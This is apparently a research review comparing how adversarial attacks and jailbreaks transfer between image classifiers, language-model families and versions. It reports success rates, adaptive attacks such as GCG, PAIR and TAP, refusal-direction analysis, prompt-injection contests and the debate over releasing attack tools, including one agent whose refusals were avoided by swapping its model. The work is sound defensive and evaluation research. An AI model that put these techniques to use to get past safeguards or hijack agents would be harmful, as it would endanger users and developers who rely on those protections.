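Adversarial inputs usually transfer better between similar architectures. On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports transfer rates of 91.1% to 93.4% between vision transformers and 72% to 82.4% between convolutional networks. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) found unexpectedly low transfer between transformers and other networks. Gupta and colleagues found that their strokes transferred less well between convolutional networks and transformers than among convolutional networks.

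But the target's training can matter a great deal even when its architecture stays the same. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested transformers against visible patches designed to fool convolutional networks. The patches' lowest and highest success rates, 40.04% and 99.97%, were both against ViT-B/16 networks, which differed in their pre-training. Someone who tested only one of these networks could have concluded either that transformers resist the patches or that they have no defence against them.

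A low transfer rate can also mean that the target is hard to attack by any method. Roy and colleagues took single-input attacks that had succeeded on one neural operator, replayed them on the other designs, and got transfer rates of 2% to 36%. They conclude that the weaknesses are largely specific to each design, and suggest combining different designs as a defence. However, even single-input attacks made directly for the target succeeded in only 9% to 25% of cases at the same 30% threshold. The transfer rates therefore don't show how much of the failure to transfer comes from the change of design.

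Comparisons between attacks have a similar problem, since an attack may transfer better only because it changes the image more. To address this, Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, ran attacks from ART and Foolbox on five convolutional networks, then cut each attack's changes back to a common maximum per pixel. They also rounded the pixel values to whole numbers, because ordinary image files store only whole numbers and rounding can undo a very small attack.

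### Gmail's file-type detector

Google uses a small convolutional network called Magika to identify file types, so that Gmail can send each attachment to the right malware scanner. Magika reads 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an attacker could send malware to the wrong scanner by changing a few of those bytes.

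Gmail was using the same Magika weights that Google had published, so white-box attacks were possible. Changing five bytes fooled Magika on about 90% of 1,130 test files. When the researchers also required popular file types to keep working, they needed 13 bytes to reach 90%. With Google's permission, they sent themselves a malicious PDF that got through Gmail, although they had to remove its file extension first.

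They then considered an attacker who doesn't have Google's weights but trains a substitute with the public code and similar data. Attacks using one substitute with the same architecture but a different random seed succeeded only 35% of the time, even with ten bytes changed. Most of the white-box success was therefore lost without any change in architecture.

Changing the architecture reduced transfer further. The attacker could recover much of the loss by training several substitutes with different depths, filter sizes and layer widths, then searching for byte changes that fooled all of them. Such changes are less likely to depend on one network's quirks. This also worked when the target read its bytes from secret positions in the file, with success rising above 90% when the attacker used thousands of varied substitutes.

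Nasr and colleagues also tested the gradient explanation directly by training the public model so that its gradients differed from those of the private one, and fewer attacks transferred. As before, training more substitutes in the same way helped the attacker. The most effective defence scrambled the bytes with one round of encryption under a secret key before they reached the network. Even an attacker with large resources then had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google deployed this defence in Gmail, so the original attacks probably no longer work there.

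### One small filter for several networks

An attack with very few parameters has little capacity to exploit features specific to one network. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) trained tiny image filters to cause errors. Each filter adds to every pixel a weighted sum of the 3-by-3 square of pixels centred on it, with nine weights for each colour channel. After training, the attacker can apply the filter to any image without querying the target.

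The researchers trained filters for three convolutional networks and then swapped them between the networks. The table shows each filter's success rate on a network as a percentage of the success rate of the filter made for that network.

| Filter made for | VGG-13 | ResNet-50 | Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, stronger changes | 100 | 102 | 96 |
| ResNet-50, stronger changes | 93 | 100 | 82 |
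| Inception-V3, stronger changes | 86 | 69 | 100 |
| VGG-13, weaker changes | 100 | 98 | 102 |
| ResNet-50, weaker changes | 50 | 100 | 51 |
| Inception-V3, weaker changes | 91 | 75 | 100 |

These rates are relative, so they can make a weak attack look strong. If the filter made for Inception fools it on 30% of images, a score of 96 means that another filter fools Inception on about 29%. The score of 102 for the VGG filter on ResNet probably reflects a slightly larger change to the images, as Warnecke and Rieck point out.

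Most of the filters carried over well, but the ResNet filter lost about half its success when the changes had to be smaller. The experiment covers only convolutional networks, which themselves process images with small filters, so it provides no evidence about transformers.

### Are vision transformers more robust?

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to relate them to each other. When these networks became popular around 2021, several studies reported that they resisted attacks better than convolutional networks. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* that the best transformer had a robust accuracy of 59.8% under AutoAttack, compared with at most 16.7% for convolutional networks.

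Shao and colleagues used published weights, and the networks differed in size and training data as well as architecture. The original vision transformers they tested had 49 to 304 million parameters and were pre-trained on 14 million images. Most of the convolutional networks were smaller and had been trained only on the standard ImageNet collection of just over a million images. They defended using published weights by arguing that a single training recipe could favour one architecture, so each network should have the settings its designers found best. They also included two convolutional networks trained on much more data, and reported that additional ordinary pre-training did little for robustness.

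They attribute this to transformers relying less on fine, rapidly varying patterns, which attacks on convolutional networks often exploit. Adding convolutional parts to a transformer improved its ordinary accuracy but made it less robust. This is some evidence that architecture affects robustness, although the hybrid networks were also trained differently.

*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compared more similar networks, a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters and a transformer called DeiT-S with 22 million. Both were trained on the same images for the same number of passes, and their ordinary accuracy was almost identical, at 76.9% and 76.8%. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

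| Test | ResNet-50, usual version | ResNet-50, modified | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, ε = 0.001 | 17.8 | not tested | 22.1 |
| AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 | 0.0 | not tested | 0.0 |
| AutoAttack, ε = 4/255, after adversarial training | 26.4 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| Textured patches on up to 10% of the image | 19.7 | 52.4 | 47.7 |

The first two rows show that the choice of ε can create or remove a difference. At ε = 0.001, the transformer is ahead by about four points. That budget is a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale, so rounding the image to 8-bit values would erase the attack. At the more usual budget of 4/255, neither network has any robustness.

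After adversarial training, the transformer DeiT-S led ResNet-50 by nine points. ResNet-50 used the ReLU function, which turns negative values into zero and has a sharp corner at zero, while DeiT-S used GELU, a smooth function of similar shape. When the researchers switched ResNet-50 to GELU, it matched DeiT-S.

For the patch attack, the difference came from data augmentation, which alters training images to make them more varied. The transformer, DeiT-S, had trained on images with pieces of other images pasted over them, but the usual ResNet-50 had not. When ResNet-50 trained with two of DeiT-S's three augmentation methods, its robust accuracy rose from 19.7% to 52.4%, higher than DeiT-S's 47.7%.

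Bai and colleagues describe these changes as giving convolutional networks the transformer's training recipe. That is accurate for the augmentation, but the activation function is part of the architecture. Their result is good evidence that a network doesn't need attention to match the transformer's robustness. It also shows that a small architectural change can make a large difference.

Their experiments partly support Shao and colleagues' worry about using one recipe for every network, because training two architectures identically can be as unfair as training them differently. Adversarial training failed for ResNet-50 with the transformer's optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. DeiT-S did much worse with the convolutional recipe than with its own. Even with its own recipe, it reached only about 4% accuracy against a short PGD attack, but this rose to 44% when the researchers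 introduced the strong augmentation gradually.

Other matched comparisons produced conflicting results. *RobustART* (2021) also aligned the training settings, and found transformers more robust to adversarial changes but less robust to natural noise. Bai and colleagues found transformers no more robust to adversarial changes, but more robust to unusual images and natural corruption.

Newer work hasn't settled the question. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) concludes that convolutional networks can match or beat transformers under PGD when size and training are similar. Its main evidence is a comparison of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S that closely matches Bai and colleagues' experiment, so it adds little independent support. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) measured how much networks rely on robust features and placed transformers ahead of most convolutional ones, although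 EfficientNet, a convolutional design, can come close. It found no link between robustness and the number of parameters. In Zimmerli and colleagues' study, which measured robustness differently, larger models had lower attack success rates.

The evidence doesn't support a general claim that either transformers or convolutional networks are safer. Early comparisons found a large advantage for transformers, but they didn't separate the effect of architecture from other causes. In the most closely matched experiment, the advantage disappeared after one change to the convolutional network.

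### Isolating the effect of architecture

A better experiment would vary architecture and training separately. Researchers could train eight networks of similar size on the same images, covering every combination of attention or convolution, ReLU or GELU, and with or without strong augmentation. Each network would need its own optimiser settings, found using the same amount of computing time. Researchers could then see whether attention helps only with some kinds of training, which they can't learn by comparing two finished networks.

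Each combination also needs several training runs. If robust accuracy has a standard deviation of one point across retrainings of the same network, the difference between two single networks has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Averaging five runs of each reduces this to about 0.6. Five runs of all eight combinations would mean training 40 networks, which helps to explain why researchers often use published weights instead.

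The test should cover a range of budgets, including some at which both types of network still classify many images correctly. It should also use several kinds of attack, because a method may work better on one architecture than on another, as PGD did with the neural operators. Results for black-box attacks should include the number of queries as well as the success rate.

To measure transfer, researchers would first replay attacks between networks with the same architecture and training but different random seeds. They would then change only the substitute's architecture, keeping the target and the size of the input changes fixed. Any further drop in success could reasonably count as an effect of architecture.

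## Do findings carry over between language-model families and versions?

Nearly all well-known language models are transformers, so differences between families come mainly from their training, including how developers taught them to refuse harmful requests, and from the safeguards around them. Tests of a hosted model usually include its owner's filters, so they can't show whether the model or the filters stopped an attack. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without such filters.

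### Thirty attacks on ten models

Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 published jailbreaks and ran them all on ten models, using the same harmful requests and the same judge, GPT-4o. Twenty of the jailbreaks succeeded on at least half of the requests for six or more models.

The average success rate across the 30 attacks varied widely between models, though. It was 78.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 74.5% for GPT-4o, 71.4% for Qwen3-14B, 29.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.1% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

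The two models with the lowest average attack success rates, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, still have serious weaknesses. Six attacks never worked on GPT-5.1, but one succeeded 94% of the time. Half of the attacks never worked on GPT-OSS-120B, but one succeeded on 82% of requests and another on 51%. Those two attacks account for almost half of its average.

Models from the same developer didn't always share weaknesses. One attack succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-5.1 but never on GPT-OSS-120B, and it worked on every request to Qwen3-14B.

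The choice of attacks probably makes the older models look worse. For 28 of the 30 attacks, Fang and colleagues tried to match a published result on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Researchers tend to publish attacks that work on the models they test, and few could have adapted their methods to GPT-5.1, which came out after most of the papers. GPT-5.1's lower average may therefore be partly due to testing it with attacks designed for other models.

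### How the mix of attacks changes the ranking

Fang and colleagues also grouped the attacks by how they search for a prompt. Sampling attacks generate several candidates and keep the best, while feedback-driven attacks revise the prompt after reading the target's replies. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Kind of attack | GPT-4 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 45.0 | 50.9 |
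| Feedback-driven | 71.5 | 26.8 |

GPT-5.1 looks slightly weaker than GPT-4 in the first row and far stronger in the second. A single robustness score averages over such rows, so it depends on how many attacks of each kind the tester included. If a share w of the attacks use sampling and the rest use feedback, the average success rates are

GPT-4: 45.0w + 71.5(1 − w)
GPT-5.1: 50.9w + 26.8(1 − w).

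GPT-5.1 gets the better score unless more than about 88% of the attacks use sampling (w > 0.88), but the size of its lead depends heavily on the mix. The gap is about 19 points (58.3% versus 38.9%) with equal numbers of each kind of attack, and about 45 points with only feedback-driven attacks.

The sampling result also depends heavily on two of the group's five attacks, which are variants from the same paper and succeeded on 90% and 94% of requests to GPT-5.1. The other three averaged about 23%. The reversal is good evidence that the choice of attacks can change a ranking, but weak evidence that GPT-5.1 is generally vulnerable to sampling attacks.

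### Reversals among newer models

The models in that comparison are older than today's leading ones, but newer tests also produce conflicting rankings. Cisco tested 15 closed models from five companies, first with single prompts and then with conversations where the attacker could respond to a refusal. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these success rates in percent.

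| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1 | 88.3 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9 | 30.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro looks much safer than Nova Micro on single prompts but much less safe in conversations. Cisco averaged about 97 conversations per model, so a gap of a few points could be chance, but the gap between these two models in conversations is more than 40 points.

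Nova Micro's lower rate in conversations is odd, because an attacker who can send several messages can always stop after the first. The two tests must therefore have differed in something besides the number of messages, such as the requests or their wording. The rankings disagree, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a longer conversation.

Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Turning on reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem before it answers, cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3% to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that reasoning is off by default for this model.

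Fixed prompts can also make models look more alike than they are. *aiXamine* (2026) gives robustness scores out of 100, where higher is safer. On one of its two sets of fixed jailbreaks, Claude 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 all scored between 94.9 and 99.5. Against PAIR, which adapts its prompts to the target, they scored 96, 75, 38 and 20 respectively. Grok 4.1 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on both fixed sets but far lower against PAIR.

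Which agent is more vulnerable also depends on the task. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), language models attacked agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and succeeded 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% of the time, respectively, across all scenarios. When the agent had to protect a secret, however, Opus failed in 30 of 60 trials and Gemini in 3. When the attacker forged an instruction from someone in authority, Opus never failed and Gemini failed in 26 of 60. These trials repeated a smaller experiment that had found the same two contrasts, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A company choosing a model for one kind of work would learn little from the overall averages.

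### The same 1,500 attacks on four companies' models

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) sent 1,500 fixed jailbreaks to leading models from four companies in June and July 2026. A program built 1,000 of the attacks from random combinations of 67 techniques, and an experienced tester put together the other 500. The requests concerned weapons and cyberattacks. The researchers called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five subject areas.

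| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among 500 expert ones |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the top two rows and the bottom two is far too large to be due to chance. It is strong evidence that companies with similarly advanced models can have very different safeguards, so a result on one company's model may not hold on another's, even when the attacks, requests and judge are identical.

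Universal attacks could still exist despite the zeros. Even if none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, the true share could still be about 0.3%, which would be over 300,000 of the more than 100 million combinations the techniques allow. The automated judge also missed 23.6% of real successes when checked against human labels, so the 75% threshold is harder to reach than it appears.

Some of the techniques raised success rates on both Grok and Gemini in every subject area, while others helped only in some cases. Experts and random search mostly found the same weak areas, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of model and subject.

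### Does a newer version inherit the old result?

A developer can fix one weakness in a new version and leave or introduce others. Using expert attacks on biological topics, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they found about as many for the newer version as for the older one, or more.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, compared three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, using two attacks. One was TAP, an adaptive search, and the other rewrote the request once in a persuasive form. A reply counted as harmful if at least four of five judge models agreed that it was. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

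| Test | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks | 5.8 | 2.7 | 8.2 |
| TAP | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| TAP, excluding empty replies | 10.1 | 9.7 | 12.1 |
| Persuasion | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Persuasion, excluding empty replies | 3.1 | 0.7 | 9.5 |

These results are compatible with the zeros that Timm and colleagues reported for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. They looked for one fixed attack that works on most requests, while Franco counted every request on which an attack succeeded and let TAP adapt to each request.

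Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, had the highest overall rate. Much of Fable 5's advantage under TAP came from its empty replies to 44% of the prompts across the two attacks. For a company worried about harmful output, an empty reply is still a successful defence. The rates that exclude empty replies measure only how often the model produces harmful content when it does reply.

Part of the apparent decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 may come from a change in the test. Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1, but argues that a better attacker should have raised both attacks' success rates by similar amounts, whereas persuasion's rose much more. However, a better attacker could help persuasion more, because persuasion depends entirely on the attacker's single rewrite, while TAP can recover from a poor first draft. Franco has not run the newer attacker on Fable 5, a test that would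 settle the question.

Fable 5 has the lowest rate whether the rule requires one judge's vote or all five. The order of the other two models depends on how many votes are required. If one is enough, the rate is 10.4% for Opus 4.8 and 9.9% for Fable 5.1.

How the models rank also depends on the subject of the request. On cybersecurity requests, the combined rate was 9.2% for Opus 4.8, 0.3% for Fable 5 and 1.2% for Fable 5.1, so a test limited to that subject would have ranked Opus last. Under TAP, Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on child-safety requests (5.5% against 10.2%), although it did worse overall. Users therefore need to test a new version in every area that matters to them.

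### Do unchanged prompts transfer?

The comparisons so far ran each attack method on every model. Replaying one model's attack prompts unchanged on another is a stricter test. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced GCG, a method that searches for a suffix meant to make a model comply with any request it is added to. The paper also reported that such suffixes worked on models they were not made for.

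Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the method on 13 open models and measured how much the suffixes raised each model's success rate compared with the same requests alone. The suffixes worked on some models, but the average increase was zero on three, including Llama 2 7B Chat and a version of Google's Gemma. They reproduced the earlier transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. The original findings were therefore at least partly reproducible, but they did not carry over to models in general.

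Suffixes made for either the 7B or the 13B version of Llama 2 also failed on the other. This is weaker evidence about transfer than it seems, because the suffixes often failed even on the version they were made for. Those made for the 13B version raised the attack success rate on that version by only 4 percentage points on average.

Meade and colleagues found that the most resistant models were trained on comparisons between better and worse replies, while models trained only on example replies were easier to break. The training method may explain the difference, but the models also came from different developers. Models that resist these suffixes can still be vulnerable to other attacks. For example, Llama 2 7B Chat often complied with harmful requests in the tests that simply repeated them.

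Readable prompts may transfer better than nonsense strings. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tested whether attacks that succeeded on the open model Vicuna also worked on other models. PAIR's prompts, which are ordinary sentences, transferred more readily than GCG's nonsense suffixes to every model tested except GPT-3.5. The paper suggests that this is because models learn from similar text and so share weaknesses to similar wording.

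### Why some prompts transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the models' internal activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations for harmful prompts and for harmless ones, then subtracted:

r = average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts.

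The result, r, is called the refusal direction. Adding it to the activations for a harmless prompt tends to make the model refuse, and subtracting it from those for a harmful prompt tends to make it comply. If a is the activation for a request alone and a′ is the activation for the request with a suffix, the suffix's push away from refusal is

a · r − a′ · r,

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If the request scores 8 alone and 3 with the suffix, the push is 5.

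The researchers made 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models and tried each suffix on 99 requests it was not made for. On all four models, suffixes with a larger push were more likely to work on new requests. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests mattered little.

Ball and colleagues found some evidence that a larger push helps cause attacks to succeed. When they changed GCG to favour suffixes with a larger push, the success rate on Llama 3.2 1B rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings. The gain is small, and choosing the best setting after seeing the results probably exaggerates it.

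Suffixes made for Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than suffixes made for Qwen worked on Llama. Qwen was also easier to jailbreak. A larger push again predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but there were too few successes from Qwen to Llama to tell whether the same was true.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, asked which pairs of models share weaknesses. They ran 33 kinds of jailbreak on 313 requests for 20 open models, with ten replies to each prompt. To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt in each model's activations. The similarity is

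number of neighbour links in both models / number of neighbour links in either model.

If two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, they share 50 of 150 distinct neighbours per prompt, so their similarity is 1/3. For very similar models, a prompt's average score on one always predicted well whether it would work on the other. Less similar models sometimes shared weaknesses too.

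Angell and colleagues then trained one model to imitate another's replies to harmless requests. The two became more similar, and jailbreaks found on the imitator worked better on the original. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. It also suggests that even if a model refuses harmful requests, someone can use its ordinary replies to build a substitute for finding jailbreaks that work on it.

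*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argues that attacks on the input text can transfer between models, while attacks on a model's internal activations do not. One plausible reason is that two models can group prompts similarly but store them in different coordinates. A change to one model's activations would then not have the same effect in the other, whereas each model converts text into its own coordinates. The paper presents transfer as a major risk because no method could find universal jailbreaks for large leading models using only prompts and replies. Timm and colleagues' random search has since found them for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

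### Two public competitions on agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which almost 2,000 people tried 1.8 million times to get agents to break their rules. The agents used 22 models in 44 scenarios, and the attackers succeeded more than 62,000 times. The researchers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. Most models broke the rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts.

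Attacks transferred especially well between models from the same developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Zou and colleagues found little connection between a model's robustness and its size, general ability or time spent reasoning. For example, GPT-4.5 is about ten times larger than GPT-4o but was not correspondingly harder to attack.

In the later contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attack success rates over about 272,000 attempts ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates had a correlation of −0.31 with the models' scores on a difficult science test, which suggests that more capable models were slightly harder to attack. But with only 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so the data are compatible with no connection or a fairly strong one.

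A model's ability is a poor guide to how well it resists attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Among Anthropic's models, however, the more capable ones resisted better, with attacks succeeding 0.5% of the time on Opus, 1.0% on Sonnet and 1.3% on Haiku. The organisers asked companies to switch off their external filters, so these differences should come mainly from the models' training.

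Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. It isn't surprising that attacks that break a robust model also work on weaker ones. Transfer would be imperfect even between identical models, because many of the attacks didn't work reliably on their original targets.

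Some prompts worked across many scenarios and models. One participant wrote 63 versions of a single template, with small changes in wording, and together they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Contestants could reuse a successful attack on other models, so transfer may look more common than it would be among attacks developed independently.

The replayed attacks also worked less often on the newer of two Gemini versions, succeeding 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model because some of the attacks were chosen for having worked on the older one. At most 369 of the 2,679 attacks were chosen for that reason. Even if all of those worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none worked on Gemini 3 Pro, the rates on the remaining attacks would be about 36% and 19%, so selection can't explain the whole improvement.

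Gemini 2.5 Pro's last place in the contest would have been a poor guide to Gemini 4's ranking in a newer test. Gray Swan, the company that ran both contests, launched a public tracker of AI risks in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the hardest to hijack with prompt injection. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases, compared with 94.3% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these public evaluations itself, though it also does private testing for AI companies. The tracker's percentages aren't comparable with the contest's, because the contest counted individual attempts and the tracker allows up to 15.

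## Do the tools help attackers?

Attackers can use these tools as easily as safety teams can, since garak, PyRIT and the libraries for attacking image classifiers are all free to download. Releasing such tools increases the danger if they let attackers do things they couldn't otherwise do, but reduces it if developers use them to fix weaknesses that attackers would have found anyway.

### The case against release

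A tool can replace the skill an attack would otherwise require. Someone who runs the Crescendo attack by hand has to know the technique and steer a whole conversation, while the operator of Dreadnode's agent only has to type a goal. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that Dheekonda, who helped build the agent, accepts that this changes the threat, because combining attacks used to require scripting expertise.

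Failed attacks also matter less when a tool can quickly try others. Dreadnode's agent can run hundreds of attacks in an afternoon, and a criminal may need only one to work.

The resulting attacks can then work on systems that the attacker never tested. An attacker can develop prompts on an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company logs the attempts or bans the account, and send only the finished prompt to a commercial service. Prompts reused this way work on some models and not others, but a tool can also run the same method from scratch on each new target. Fang and colleagues found that many of the jailbreaks they rebuilt worked on most of the models they tried, and they warn that their system could make misuse easier for the same reasons.

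Safety training in the attacking model is a small obstacle to misuse. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the agent sometimes refuses to build an attack because its underlying model classifies the goal as harmful. Dreadnode avoided the problem by using a Kimi model from Moonshot, and an attacker could do the same.

### The case for release

Attackers already share their methods. Open Measures, a threat-intelligence company, found that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram, according to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*. Dheekonda argues that since the techniques are public, the greater risk is that defenders fail to test their systems before criminals do. But Dheekonda also says the agent changes access and scale, which is what critics worry about.

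Small companies gain the most from open tools. A team that has built a chatbot on someone else's model can run garak, but it can't train its own equivalent of GPT-Red. Published attacks can also lead to fixes, as probably happened with GPT-3.5 after JailbreakBench released its adversarial strings.

### When does publication reduce the danger?

Suppose a developer needs r days to repair a weakness after learning of it. If a researcher publishes the attack without warning, criminals can use it for r days. If nobody publishes it, there is a probability q that criminals find it themselves. They can then use it for n days before the developer notices, and for r more days until the repair. Publication shortens the expected period of danger if

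q(n + r) > r, which means q > r / (n + r).

If the repair takes 30 days and unnoticed use lasts 60 days, publication helps if q is above 1/3. If the repair takes 180 days, q has to be above 3/4. If no repair is possible, publication never helps by this measure. This is roughly the case for an open-weight model, because its developer can't change the copies that people have already downloaded.

This calculation treats every day of use as equally harmful. If publication doubles the number of attackers who use the method, the threshold in the first example rises from 1/3 to 2/3.

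A developer may be able to block a known string quickly, but retraining takes longer and often fixes only part of the problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as many times on the company's hardest direct-injection test as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier.

When an attack works on several companies' models, each company may take a different amount of time to fix it. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on the other models too. Publishing such an attack after Anthropic had fixed it could still put the other companies' users at risk.

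### Do real attackers use gradients?

Criminals have had access to image-attack libraries since 2016, but Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients.

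Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the system gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. According to their slides, most of these pages were simply unlike anything in the training data.

Two researchers then examined 100 of the pages and tried to work out how each had confused the detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) reprint the counts in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20), all of which anyone could do with an image editor. The counts for all the tricks add up to 147, so some pages combined more than one.

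The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but it can't rule out gradient attacks. A person looking at a page would probably miss a change of a few brightness steps per pixel, and Yuan and colleagues point out that only the attacker could confirm how a page was made. In the slides, the answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Apruzzese and colleagues explain the attackers' behaviour by arguing that attackers choose the easiest method that works. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and relied only on its knowledge of phishing. An attack library adds little when a simple change, such as blurring a logo, is enough to avoid detection.

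The same reasoning suggests that attackers could change their methods if detectors learned to handle blurred logos, or if AI agents made attack libraries easier to use. Phishers also have another reason to want subtler changes. In experiments with 470 people, Yuan and colleagues found that users recognised real phishing pages that had got past the detector more easily than ordinary phishing pages.

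There is little newer evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, repeats that no concrete case exists, but it cites the 2022 study for this. It adds that intruders don't normally have a detector's gradients or a way to query it. Gmail's file-type detector is an exception, because it used weights that Google had published.

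### What attackers do with language models

Cisco's security researchers collected prompt logs that attackers had left on their own computers. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, reports that the logs contained no sophisticated encoding or tricks. Attackers usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. These attackers failed to cover their tracks, so more careful attackers may work differently.

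In the logs, novices using AI produced malicious programs that worked but did little, and they struggled to improve them, while experts built far more capable ones. A tool that supplies ready-made attacks may therefore help beginners without making them as capable as experts.

Many criminals can avoid jailbreaking by running an open-weight model with its refusals removed, which leaves them little need for a tool that finds jailbreaks. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) describes a study of 16 criminal forums by the security company Bitsight. Talk of jailbreaks grew by about three quarters between February and August 2026, but skilled members were moving to open-weight models, and some removed the models' refusals themselves. These findings come from forum posts, which measure interest rather than use.

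Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking because the attacker has to manipulate an agent that somebody else chose. A tool that finds reliable injections could therefore be more useful to criminals than one that finds jailbreaks.

*AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes Google's search for prompt injections in an archive of public web pages. Google's researchers looked for common phrases such as "if you are an AI", had Gemini classify the matches and checked the results by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business or instructions to keep AI systems away. The few attempts at data theft were simple, and Google saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

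This is some evidence that publication had not led to widespread attacks by early 2026. However, the archive leaves out most social media, and a search for familiar phrases would miss many of the unusual prompts an automated attacker might write.

Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a larger search, reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages. A few templates accounted for most of the injections. In 5,200 experiments on 13 models, the models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time. Smaller models reading plain text followed them most often.

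Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint thinks templates shared between websites suggest organised tooling. That is possible, but website owners who copied the same text from a forum would produce the same pattern.

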